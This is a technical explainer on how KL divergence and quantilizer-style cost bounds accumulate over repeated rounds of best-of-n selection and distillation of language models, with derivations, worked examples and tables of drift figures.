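# How KL divergence and quantilizer cost bounds accumulate over repeated rounds of best-of-n distillation

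## Best-of-n selection, distillation and quantilizers

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to get better answers from a language model. It draws n independent answers to the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the answer with the highest score. Distillation then trains a model to give answers of that quality at the first attempt. A developer can repeat both steps on each newly trained model, and each round moves the model further from the original. This matters because developers usually know the original model best. They have tested it and have some idea how often it does harm, but this knowledge applies less and less to later models.

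Suppose a user asks a model for a one-sentence summary of a news story about a flood, and the model writes four. A reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them 0.3, 1.7, −0.4 and 0.9. Best-of-4 returns the second summary. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the choice. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the developer wants and may miss part of it. A reward model that scores vivid detail highly might well give 1.7 to a summary with an invented death toll.

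*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, estimates that best-of-n takes roughly n times as much compute as generating a single answer, and the developer has to spend that compute on every prompt a user sends. Distillation moves the extra compute into training. In the simplest version, the developer runs best-of-n on a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. If the training works perfectly, a single sample from the trained model (the student) has exactly the same distribution as the selected answers. A round consists of one best-of-n selection from the current model, followed by one distillation into the next.

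A developer could in principle run one round with a very large n, but Sessa and colleagues give three reasons against it. Too large an n eventually over-optimises the reward model, so that the score improves while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. It also magnifies any error in estimating how an answer ranks among its rivals, and makes drawing the candidates prohibitively slow. They propose keeping n small and updating the anchor, the model that supplies the candidates, during training. This works because applying best-of-n to a model that already gives best-of-n answers is equivalent to applying best-of-n² to the original. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore match best-of-1,024 with only twenty draws per prompt, assuming the same reward in every round and perfect distillation. A model that reaches best-of-1,024 in small steps has still optimised against the reward model as much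 as one that got there in a single round, so the over-optimisation problem remains, but the developer can stop after any step.

### Two measures of drift

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write π(y) for the probability of answer y. Here π₀ is the base model, before any selection, and π₁, π₂ and so on are the models after each round. All quantities below are for a single prompt; a figure for a whole model is an average over prompts.

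Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it is natural to describe an answer by its rank. An answer's quantile u is the fraction of the base model's answers that it beats or equals under the proxy reward. An answer at quantile 0.9 beats or equals three random answers from the base model with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, compared with 0.5³, or 0.125, for an answer at the median. Best-of-4 therefore favours the higher-ranked answer by a factor of nearly six, regardless of the actual scores. Quantiles are always measured against the base model, even when later rounds draw their candidates from a better one.

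The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability:

KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₁(y) ln[π₁(y) / π₀(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every answer and positive otherwise.

A model with two possible answers, a better and a worse one, each with probability 0.5, illustrates the calculation. Best-of-2 returns the worse answer only if both draws produce it, so after exact distillation the worse answer has probability 0.25 and the better one 0.75. The KL divergence of the distilled model from the original is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.131 nats.

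The other measure is the maximum ratio, the largest factor by which the new model raises the probability of any answer. In the two-answer case it is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. Both measures are small here, but the maximum ratio can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the base model invents a death toll in one out of a thousand flood summaries and the new model does so in one out of a hundred, with the probabilities of all other answers scaled down evenly. The divergence is only 0.014 nats, about a ninth of the previous figure, because the new model still seldom gives the answer whose probability has changed most. The maximum ratio is 10. If the invented toll is the only harmful answer, expected harm has also risen tenfold, despite the small KL divergence.

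Over several rounds the two measures accumulate differently. For any single answer the ratios multiply: π₂/π₀ equals π₂/π₁ times π₁/π₀. The maximum ratio after k rounds therefore cannot exceed the product of the k separate maxima. The logarithms of the ratios add, but the KL divergence averages them, and each round changes the distribution that does the averaging. A second round of best-of-2 on the two-answer model, with the same reward, gives these figures:

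| Model | Better answer | Worse answer | KL from π₀ (nats) | Maximum ratio to π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| π₁ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 1.5 |
| π₂ | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.459 | 1.875 |

The second round multiplies the maximum ratio by 1.25, taking it from 1.5 to 1.875. It also moves the model 0.123 nats from π₁, so the KL divergences of the two rounds sum to 0.253 nats, but π₂ is 0.459 nats from π₀. The total exceeds the sum because π₂ gives the better answer more often than π₁ does, so the first round's log ratio averages 0.337 nats under π₂, compared with 0.131 under π₁. In this case, a developer who added up the KL divergence of each round would underestimate the total drift by almost half.

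### Quantilizers

The maximum ratio is important because of the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI announced the work in *New paper* (2015), where the motivating case is a system that is instructed to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash. Money is the proxy reward, and the crash is a cost that nobody specified. Taylor's remedy starts from a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. A quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), keeping the relative weights of the base distribution.

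No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It follows that the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. The expected cost is thus at most ten times the base value for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. In the flood example above, the rate of invented tolls rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, which is the largest increase a 0.1-quantilizer permits. Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest proxy reward of all strategies that satisfy such a bound.

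For a quantilizer, the KL divergence nearly equals the log of the largest probability ratio. Ignoring ties at the cut-off, every answer it can return is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. In best-of-n, the ratio rises gradually with an answer's rank instead of jumping at a threshold, so the KL divergence is smaller than the log of the largest ratio. That largest ratio is at most n, because an answer can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. One exact round of best-of-n therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

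*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee depends on how far the proxy can misjudge an action because it omits part of the designer's goal. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If instead the proxy can underrate by any amount but overrate only by a limited amount, either imitating the base distribution or optimising the proxy outright gives a better guarantee. If both errors are unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

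Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. They did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation on one task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory guaranteed performance on only one task, a pinball game, where imitation did better. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule, which is a problem for any distilled model.

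MIRI also noted at the outset that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution, and that they behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The warning about repeated games concerns a system that makes many decisions, whose costs may come from how those decisions combine. Repeated distillation raises a different problem. From the second round on, the candidates come from a model that was itself produced by selection, and the designer's reasons for trusting π₀ do not automatically extend to it.

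### Repeated selection in practice

Sessa and colleagues trace best-of-n for language models to work by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. Within three years, developers were training models on the selected answers and repeating the process, usually calling this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) gives a clear example. In each round, the current model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and is then fine-tuned on the highest-reward answer to each prompt.

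*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, using only rejection sampling up to the fourth. The procedure was more complicated than the loop above. Meta scored the candidates with the best reward model available at the time, so the ranking could change between versions, and in later iterations it added top answers from all earlier iterations to the training data. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates.

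More recent systems use rounds that fit the definition only loosely. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes four cycles for a model that handles images and text. The team kept answers that a verifier marked as correct, instead of ranking them, and used hand-written filters to remove faults such as endless repetition. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world agents. Its developers drew four candidates per query between two stages of reinforcement learning, then trained a clean pre-training checkpoint on the filtered results. Restarting from that checkpoint might matter if distillation is imperfect, but with perfect distillation it would make no difference, because only the student's final distribution counts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that the literature documents such choices poorly,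 including how to sequence the rounds.

Google DeepMind's Best-of-N Distillation (BOND) comes closest to the theory, because it trains the student to match the best-of-n distribution. The practical version, J-BOND, distils best-of-2 from an anchor that is a moving average of the student, updated slightly at every training step. It has no separate rounds, so describing it as k rounds is an idealisation. Sessa and colleagues state that J-BOND produced the open models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1.

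Of Google DeepMind's reports on Gemma 2, 3 and 4, only the one on Gemma 3 names BOND. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes an algorithm similar to that of Gemma 1.1, with a new reward model an order of magnitude larger than the model in training. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning phase builds on "improved versions" of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies, but the report does not describe the improvements. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states only that post-training resembled that of Gemma 3, with the addition of a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It is reasonable to guess that Gemma 4 also used BOND, but the report does not confirm it. The post-training sections of the three reports give neither the number of anchor updates nor the KL divergence from the starting model, so an outsider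 cannot work out from them how far any of these models has drifted.

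## How far one round moves the model

After exact distillation, the drift from one round is the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. The formula ln n − (n−1)/n gives this divergence for a model that almost never repeats an answer. For language models in general, the formula is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high for prompts with few plausible answers. Researchers nonetheless used it for several years as though it were exact for every model.

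### Deriving the formula

Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that no single answer has a noticeable probability. The quantile of a random answer from the base model is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an answer at or below quantile u only if all n draws fall there, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the selected answer's quantile:

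p(u) = n·u^(n−1)

The base model's density is 1 at every quantile, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which one round multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u. With n = 4, the factor is 4 at the top quantile and 0.5 at the median. Answers above quantile 0.63 gain probability and the rest lose it.

The KL divergence is the average log of this factor over the selected answers:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln[n·u^(n−1)] du = ln n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln u du

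Integration by parts turns the last integral into the change in uⁿ ln u between 0 and 1, which is zero, minus ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du, which is 1/n. Hence

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

The first term is the log of the factor at the very top. The second accounts for the selected answer usually falling a little short of the top. This second term approaches 1 as n grows, so at large n each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats.

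| n | ln n | KL from the formula (nats) | Win rate, n/(n+1) | True KL with two equally likely answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 0.693 |
| 1,024 | 6.931 | 5.932 | 0.999 | 0.693 |

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer outscores a fresh one from the base model. The n candidates and the fresh answer are n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer wins with probability n/(n+1). This too assumes that the model does not repeat answers.

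In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* stated that the formula is exact for distributions without point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). Best-of-n resembles drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution, as a quantilizer with q = 1/n does, and its divergence is less than 1 nat below the quantilizer's ln n. The divergence grows slowly with n, so heavy optimisation takes many draws. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach the same divergence.

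### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible answers, and those it can give have positive probability. The condition about point masses therefore never strictly holds. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound for such models, and showed with a fair coin how loose it can be. The coin is the two-answer model of the previous section. After best-of-n the worse answer has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

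KL = ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x)

The binary entropy h is never negative, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. By n = 16 it is practically at that limit. The formula keeps rising, to 5.932 nats at n = 1,024, even though the model already gives the better answer almost every time and further draws can change very little.

The proof assigns each answer a slice of the quantile scale as wide as its probability. An answer with probability 0.2 that beats 30% of the base model's answers occupies the slice from 0.3 to 0.5. Best-of-n is equivalent to drawing n uniformly random points on the scale and returning the answer whose slice contains the highest one. The highest point lands in a slice from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Selection also shifts this point towards the upper end of its slice, and the KL formula includes that shift in the divergence. But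 every point in a slice represents the same answer, so the shift doesn't affect the model's output. The formula therefore exceeds the true divergence by exactly the amount that shifts within slices contribute.

Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two answers have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to tied scores, provided that tied answers keep their relative frequencies, as they do when best-of-n breaks ties at random. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, under which discarding information about two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. Here, the discarded information is the position within the slice.

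### When the gap is large

Beirami and colleagues bounded the gap between the formula and the true divergence:

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) Σ π₀(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the right-hand side is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no answer has probability above δ, the sum is at most δ, and the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much smaller than 1. When δ is one in a million, the gap for best-of-16 is at most 0.0005 nats. For best-of-1,024 the bound is 2.1 nats, which is too weak to be of much use.

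This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With L equally likely answers and n large but much smaller than L, most selected answers come from slices near the top, where the density n·u^(n−1) rises by a proportion of about n/L across each slice. A density that rises evenly by a small proportion s has a divergence of about s²/24 from a flat one, so the gap is about (n/L)²/24. For a million answers and n = 1,024, this is less than a ten-millionth of a nat.

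The probability of the highest-scoring answer, ε, usually matters more. As n grows, best-of-n returns this answer almost every time, so the divergence levels off at ln(1/ε) and the gap approaches ln(nε) − 1. Beirami and colleagues' lower bound for finite n implies that, when ε is small, the top answer alone adds at least 0.03 nats to the gap at n = 1/ε, 1.3 nats at ten times that n, and 3.6 nats at a hundred times. In their calculations for uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 answers, the divergence levelled off when n was roughly equal to the number of answers.

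A common answer therefore affects the gap only if it ranks high. Suppose a model gives the same stock refusal 30% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. If the reward model ranks the refusal last, best-of-16 moves the model 1.84 nats, matching the formula, because the refusal almost never wins. If the reward model ranks the refusal first, the model moves only 1.19 nats, and more draws could not move it beyond ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats.

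The divergence can also level off and then climb again. In one constructed example, the best of five answers has a probability of one in ten thousand and the other four are equally likely. The divergence soon settles near ln 4 (1.4 nats) and stays there until n approaches 10,000, when best-of-n begins to find the rare answer. It then rises towards ln 10,000 (9.2 nats). A rare answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model would produce the same pattern, so a flat curve at moderate n doesn't show that the drift has ended.

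The gap can appear at small n on real prompts. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For the two prompts with the least varied replies, including a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n = 20. The reward was the model's own log-probability for each answer, so the most common answer was also the best, which made the divergence more likely to level off early. A second test, which rewarded short answers, showed similar trends. The average for a whole model depends on the mixture of prompts. If half the prompts behaved like the coin and half were fully open-ended, best-of-64 would move the model 1.93 nats on average, compared with 3.17 from the formula.

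### Estimating the true divergence

An exact calculation needs the probability of every possible answer, which is out of reach for a language model. The developer can, however, compute the base model's probability for any answer that best-of-n selects. Beirami and colleagues built an estimator on this one number, ε:

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] ln{[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε}

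The second part treats the selected answer as the top slice of the scale, from 1−ε to 1, and the first part treats everything below that slice as continuous. If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring answer, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. Developers seldom know which answer scores highest, so the practical version sets ε to the probability of each selected answer and averages the resulting values of d(ε).

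For the coin at n = 4, the true divergence is 0.459 nats, the estimator gives 0.499, and the formula gives 0.636. The estimator never exceeds the formula, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. The conjecture is unproven, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials supported it. Single estimates can vary widely when a rare, high-scoring answer turns up in only some batches. A developer who needs a guaranteed ceiling on drift should therefore use the formula, though the estimator is better for a realistic figure.

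### Other measures of the same move

The density n·u^(n−1) also determines other measures of distance. Mroueh derived the bounds in this table, which hold with equality under the same conditions as the KL formula.

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of new model from base | ln n − (n−1)/n | 0.636 | 3.175 | 5.932 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | ln[n²/(2n−1)] | 0.827 | 3.474 | 6.239 |
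| Rényi divergence, infinite order | ln n | 1.386 | 4.159 | 6.931 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.25 | 511.25 |
| Total variation distance | n^(−1/(n−1)) · (n−1)/n | 0.472 | 0.921 | 0.992 |
| Hellinger distance | 2(√n−1)²/(n+1) | 0.400 | 1.508 | 1.875 |
| KL divergence of base from new model | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.84 | 1,016.07 |

The Rényi divergences form a family with an adjustable order α:

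D_α = ln[Σ π₁(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α)] / (α−1) ≤ ln[n^α / (α(n−1) + 1)] / (α−1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to the answers whose probability has risen most. At infinite order, the divergence is the log of the largest ratio of new to old probability, and it is at most ln n. The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of new to old probability among the new model's answers, minus 1. After best-of-64, the new model's answers are on average about 32 times as likely as they were under the base model.

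Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. If the proxy reward is never wrong by more than e, Mroueh's analysis implies that the true average gain differs from the proxy's by at most 2e times the total variation. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities and, in the form used here, ranges from 0 to 2.

The KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over the base model's answers instead of the new model's. It measures how much less probable the new model has made those answers, and it grows almost in proportion to n. Best-of-64 multiplies the probability of a median answer by 64 × 0.5⁶³, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. For the coin, the ordinary KL divergence never exceeds 0.693 nats, but the divergence in this direction reaches 21.5 nats at n = 64. A developer who wants the student to keep some of the base model's variety would learn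 more from this measure than from the ordinary KL divergence.

For an exact round on a model that never gives the same answer twice, the KL divergence and the log of the maximum ratio differ by less than 1 nat. When answers repeat, the difference can be larger. Suppose a prompt has one standard reply and one rare reply, which the reward model scores higher. If the base model gives the rare reply once in ten thousand times, best-of-10 makes it almost ten times as likely, but the true KL divergence is only 0.0014 nats, a thousandth of what the formula gives. A low KL estimate therefore does not rule out a high maximum ratio. If the rare reply is harmful, the formula's overestimate is a better warning than the true KL divergence.

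KL divergence and the maximum ratio can also rank two methods differently. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing until an answer passes a score threshold. If the threshold admits the top fraction q of answers, this procedure is a quantilizer with a win rate of 1 − q/2. It needs q = 0.4 to match the 80% win rate of best-of-4. Its KL divergence is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.916 nats, which is higher than best-of-4's 0.636, but its maximum ratio is 2.5 instead of 4. Best-of-n is therefore better for limiting average drift, while the quantilizer is better for limiting the largest increase in any answer's probability.

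### Soft best-of-n and recent bounds

In plain best-of-n, the developer can control drift only by changing n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control. The method draws n candidates, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the candidate's score and β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, which gives back the base model. As β grows, the method approaches plain best-of-n. Unlike in plain best-of-n, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. For the four flood summaries in the previous section, with scores of 0.3, 1.7, −0.4 and 0.9, setting β to 1 gives selection probabilities of 14%, 55%, 7% and 25%.

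As n increases with β fixed, the distribution of selected answers approaches a tilted distribution proportional to π₀(y)·exp(βr(y)). No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher expected reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the selected answers' distribution and the tilted one falls in proportion to 1/n. This guarantee weakens rapidly as β increases, so it gives no useful bound for plain best-of-n.

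Two later papers bound the distance from the base model itself. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for scores between 0 and R, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most ln{n / [1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)]}. This bound depends only on n, β and R, so it is the same whether high-scoring answers are common or rare under the base model, although the true divergence is much smaller when they are common.

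Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) took account of that difference in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. They proved that soft best-of-n never moves further from the base model than the tilted distribution does. They also gave a second upper bound, which a developer can estimate by calculating ln n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities for each batch of candidates, then averaging over many batches. For the four flood summaries, this calculation gives 0.26 nats. On average, the second bound exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than ln 2, and it is never looser than the bound of Aminian and colleagues. In their experiments on small artificial distributions, 16 batches were enough for a reliable upper bound.

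Neither paper improves on the older results for plain best-of-n. When selection always takes the top candidate, the entropy is zero and the sample-based bound rises to ln n, which is above the formula's value. The tilted distribution's divergence becomes ln(1/ε), where the true divergence stops growing anyway.

Plain best-of-n is itself a tilted distribution, but its reward is the log of the quantile u instead of the raw score. Its density is n·exp[(n−1) ln u], a tilt of strength n−1. It therefore raises the average of ln u as efficiently as possible per nat of drift. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that it is equally efficient for the raw score only when the scores follow one particular exponential distribution, which no finite set of answers can match exactly. With d equally likely answers and scores of the corresponding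 form, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

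## Repeating the selection with the same reward

If every round uses the same ranking and distillation is exact, k rounds of best-of-n produce the same model as one round of best-of-n^k. The single-round formula, with n^k in place of n, therefore gives the final model's KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is larger than the sum of the divergences between successive models, and can be hundreds of times larger when there are many small rounds.

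### Why the rounds multiply

If a developer splits the four flood summaries into two pairs and keeps the better one from each, the winners score 1.7 and 0.9. The better of these winners is also the best of the four. After an exact round of best-of-2, a sample from π₁ is distributed like the winner of one such pair, so the better of two samples from π₁ is distributed like the best of four draws from π₀. Each further round of best-of-n multiplies the equivalent number of base-model draws by n.

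For the general proof, let F₀(t) be the probability that an answer from π₀ scores at most t, and let F_j(t) be the same probability for π_j. Best-of-n returns a score of at most t only if all n independent draws score at most t, so

F_j(t) = F_{j−1}(t)ⁿ

Applying this k times gives

F_k(t) = F₀(t)^(n^k)

A single best-of-N selection from π₀ gives the score distribution F₀(t)^N, which matches that of k rounds of best-of-n when N = n^k. If no two answers have the same score, the distribution of scores determines the probability of every answer, so the two resulting models are identical. The rounds can also differ in size, so best-of-2 and best-of-8 in either order give best-of-16.

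Sessa and colleagues stated this identity informally, but researchers on genetic algorithms already knew an equivalent result. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, analysed tournament selection, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks s members of a population at random and copies the best one into the next generation. The winner falls below a given fitness level only if all s entrants do, so one generation raises the share of the population below that level to the power s, and t generations raise it to the power s^t. The equation closely matched a simulation with 256 members and tournaments of three.

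Goldberg and Deb also estimated that the best member takes about (ln N + ln ln N)/ln s generations to fill all but one place in a population of size N. For N = 256 and s = 2, this is about 10.5 generations. The same calculation applies to a language model that gives its top-scoring answer once in 256 samples. After 11 rounds of best-of-2, it would give any other answer less than once in 256 samples.

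### Ties and other conditions

The identity still holds for tied scores under the usual tie-breaking rules. Sessa and colleagues suggest ranking tied answers in an arbitrary strict order, and the proof applies unchanged if that order stays the same in every round. The developer can also pick at random among the tied candidates. The proof then gives the probability of each score, and the random choice keeps the relative frequencies of equally scored answers the same as in π₀. This holds in every round, so k rounds still match a single selection.

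A rule that changes those frequencies breaks the identity. Suppose two answers have the same score, the base model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a developer removes duplicates from each batch before choosing at random. Two rounds of best-of-2 leave the rarer answer's probability at 0.1, because a batch of two that contains both answers has one copy of each. One round of best-of-4 raises it to 0.172, because a single copy of the rarer answer has the same chance of being chosen as three copies of the common one.

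The ranking must also stay the same in every round. A retrained reward model that reverses the order of some answers, or random noise in the scores, would break the identity. The student must reproduce the selected distribution exactly, since the next round draws its candidates from the student.

The identity also applies to each prompt separately. If a developer runs two rounds of best-of-4 but leaves half the prompts out of the second, the model matches best-of-16 on the prompts used in both rounds. It matches best-of-4 on the rest if the second round doesn't change its answers to them, so no single value of n describes the model.

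As the number of rounds k grows, F₀(t)^(n^k) tends to zero for every score t below the highest, so the model ends up giving only top-scoring answers. If the developer breaks ties at random, it gives them in the same proportions as π₀ did. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, described this limit using a two-player game. Each player chooses a model, and a player's payoff is the average log of the probability that an answer from their model beats or equals one from the opponent's. They proved that repeated best-of-n converges to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching models. Any model that gives only top-scoring answers is an equilibrium, so the game alone does not determine the limit when several answers tie for the top score.

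### Total drift and the sum over rounds

For a model that almost never repeats an answer, putting n^k into the single-round formula gives the total divergence:

KL(π_k ‖ π₀) = k ln n − 1 + n^(−k)

Each model is also a best-of-n selection from its predecessor, so each round moves it by ln n − 1 + 1/n. Adding up the k rounds gives

Σ KL(π_j ‖ π_{j−1}) = k (ln n − 1 + 1/n)

The total exceeds this sum by k(1 − 1/n) − (1 − n^(−k)), which is zero for a single round and positive for two or more. Four routes to best-of-1,024 show how much the difference can matter:

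| Route | KL of each round (nats) | Sum over rounds (nats) | KL from π₀ (nats) | Draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of best-of-2 | 0.193 | 1.93 | 5.93 | 20 |
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 0.636 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 20 |
| Two rounds of best-of-32 | 2.497 | 4.99 | 5.93 | 64 |
| One round of best-of-1,024 | 5.932 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 1,024 |

All four routes end at the same model. A developer who took the first route and added up the KL divergence of each round would report less than a third of the final model's actual KL divergence from the original model.

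The total differs from the sum of the rounds' KL divergences for the same reason as in the two-round coin example. The total averages every round's log ratio over answers from the final model, while each round's own KL divergence averages that round's log ratio over answers from the model the round produced.

The final-model averages are easy to calculate. An answer at quantile u of the base model is at quantile u^(n^(j−1)) of π_{j−1}. Round j therefore multiplies its probability by n·u^((n−1)·n^(j−1)), and the log of this factor is

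ln n + (n−1)·n^(j−1)·ln u

Under π_k, the average of ln u is −n^(−k), by the same integral as in the single-round derivation. Round j therefore contributes

ln n − (n−1)·n^(j−1−k)

to the total. For the last round, this is just the ordinary single-round KL divergence. For earlier rounds, the amount subtracted from ln n is smaller by a factor of n for each round that has followed.

In the ten-round route, the tenth round contributes 0.193 nats, the ninth 0.443 and the eighth 0.568. The first contributes 0.692, almost the full ln 2. After the first round, some of the model's answers still came from the middle and lower part of the range, where best-of-2 had raised probabilities only slightly or lowered them. The next nine rounds removed nearly all of those answers. The remaining answers come almost entirely from the top of the range, where the first round nearly doubled each answer's probability.

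If the ranking stays the same, the total KL divergence from the original model is at least the sum of the divergences from each round, even if answers repeat or tie. Each round multiplies the probability of higher-ranked answers by at least as large a factor as that of lower-ranked ones, and later rounds make higher-ranked answers more common. An earlier round's log ratio therefore has at least as high an average under the final model as it had when the round ended. If a later round used a different ranking, it could partly reverse the earlier changes and make the total smaller than the sum.

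By the same formula, round k adds ln n − (n−1)/n^k nats to the KL divergence from the base model, an amount that soon approaches ln n. With best-of-2, the first round adds 0.193 nats, the second 0.443, and every round after the sixth about 0.69. The divergence from the base model therefore grows almost linearly with the number of rounds, although each model is only 0.193 nats from the one before. Sessa and colleagues observed a linear rise in this divergence when training with J-BOND.

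### Many small rounds

Best-of-n needs a whole number of draws, but the distribution it produces does not. Beirami and colleagues note that its formula extends to any real n of at least 1, although it is not obvious how to sample from the result. A student could still train towards such a distribution, with n = 1.07 for example, and the proof of the identity would still hold. This makes it possible to reach best-of-1,024 in as many steps as desired:

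| Rounds | n in each round | KL of each round (nats) | Sum over rounds (nats) | KL from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.193 | 1.93 | 5.93 |
| 100 | 1.072 | 0.00235 | 0.235 | 5.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.007 | 0.000024 | 0.024 | 5.93 |

To see why the sum vanishes, write δ for ln n. The KL divergence of one round is δ − 1 + e^(−δ), which is close to δ²/2 when δ is small. Reaching best-of-N in k rounds requires δ = (ln N)/k, so the sum is about

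k·δ²/2 = (ln N)²/(2k)

The sum of the per-round divergences tends to zero as k grows, while the total divergence from the original model stays at ln N − 1 + 1/N. For small steps, KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. If a distance is divided into a hundred equal steps, the square of each step is one ten-thousandth of the square of the whole distance, so the hundred squares add up to one hundredth of it.

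A limit on the KL divergence of each round therefore does not cap the total. Suppose a developer allows 0.01 nats per round and runs 100 rounds. The limits add up to 1 nat, but the model can end up 13.5 nats from π₀. A round that uses the full limit corresponds to best-of-n with n ≈ 1.156, and 100 of these rounds are equivalent to a single round with n of about two million. With a limit of c nats per round, the total after k rounds is roughly k√(2c) − 1 nats, so cutting the limit to a quarter only about halves the total.

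When rounds are small and the ranking is fixed, the sum of √(2·KL) over the rounds is a better guide to the total KL divergence than the sum of the KL divergences. For the 100-round route to best-of-1,024, this sum is 6.85, close to ln 1,024 = 6.93, and subtracting 1 gives nearly the right total. Comparing the final policy directly with π₀ is safer because it does not depend on the ranking staying the same.

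A developer could also make small steps with ordinary sampling. One scheme that Goldberg and Deb analysed picks two members of the population and keeps the better one with probability p > 1/2. With p = 0.55, each round moves the model only 0.0017 nats. This scheme does not follow the n^k identity exactly, but its small steps accumulate in a similar way. After 70 rounds the steps sum to 0.12 nats, but the model is about 4.8 nats from π₀.

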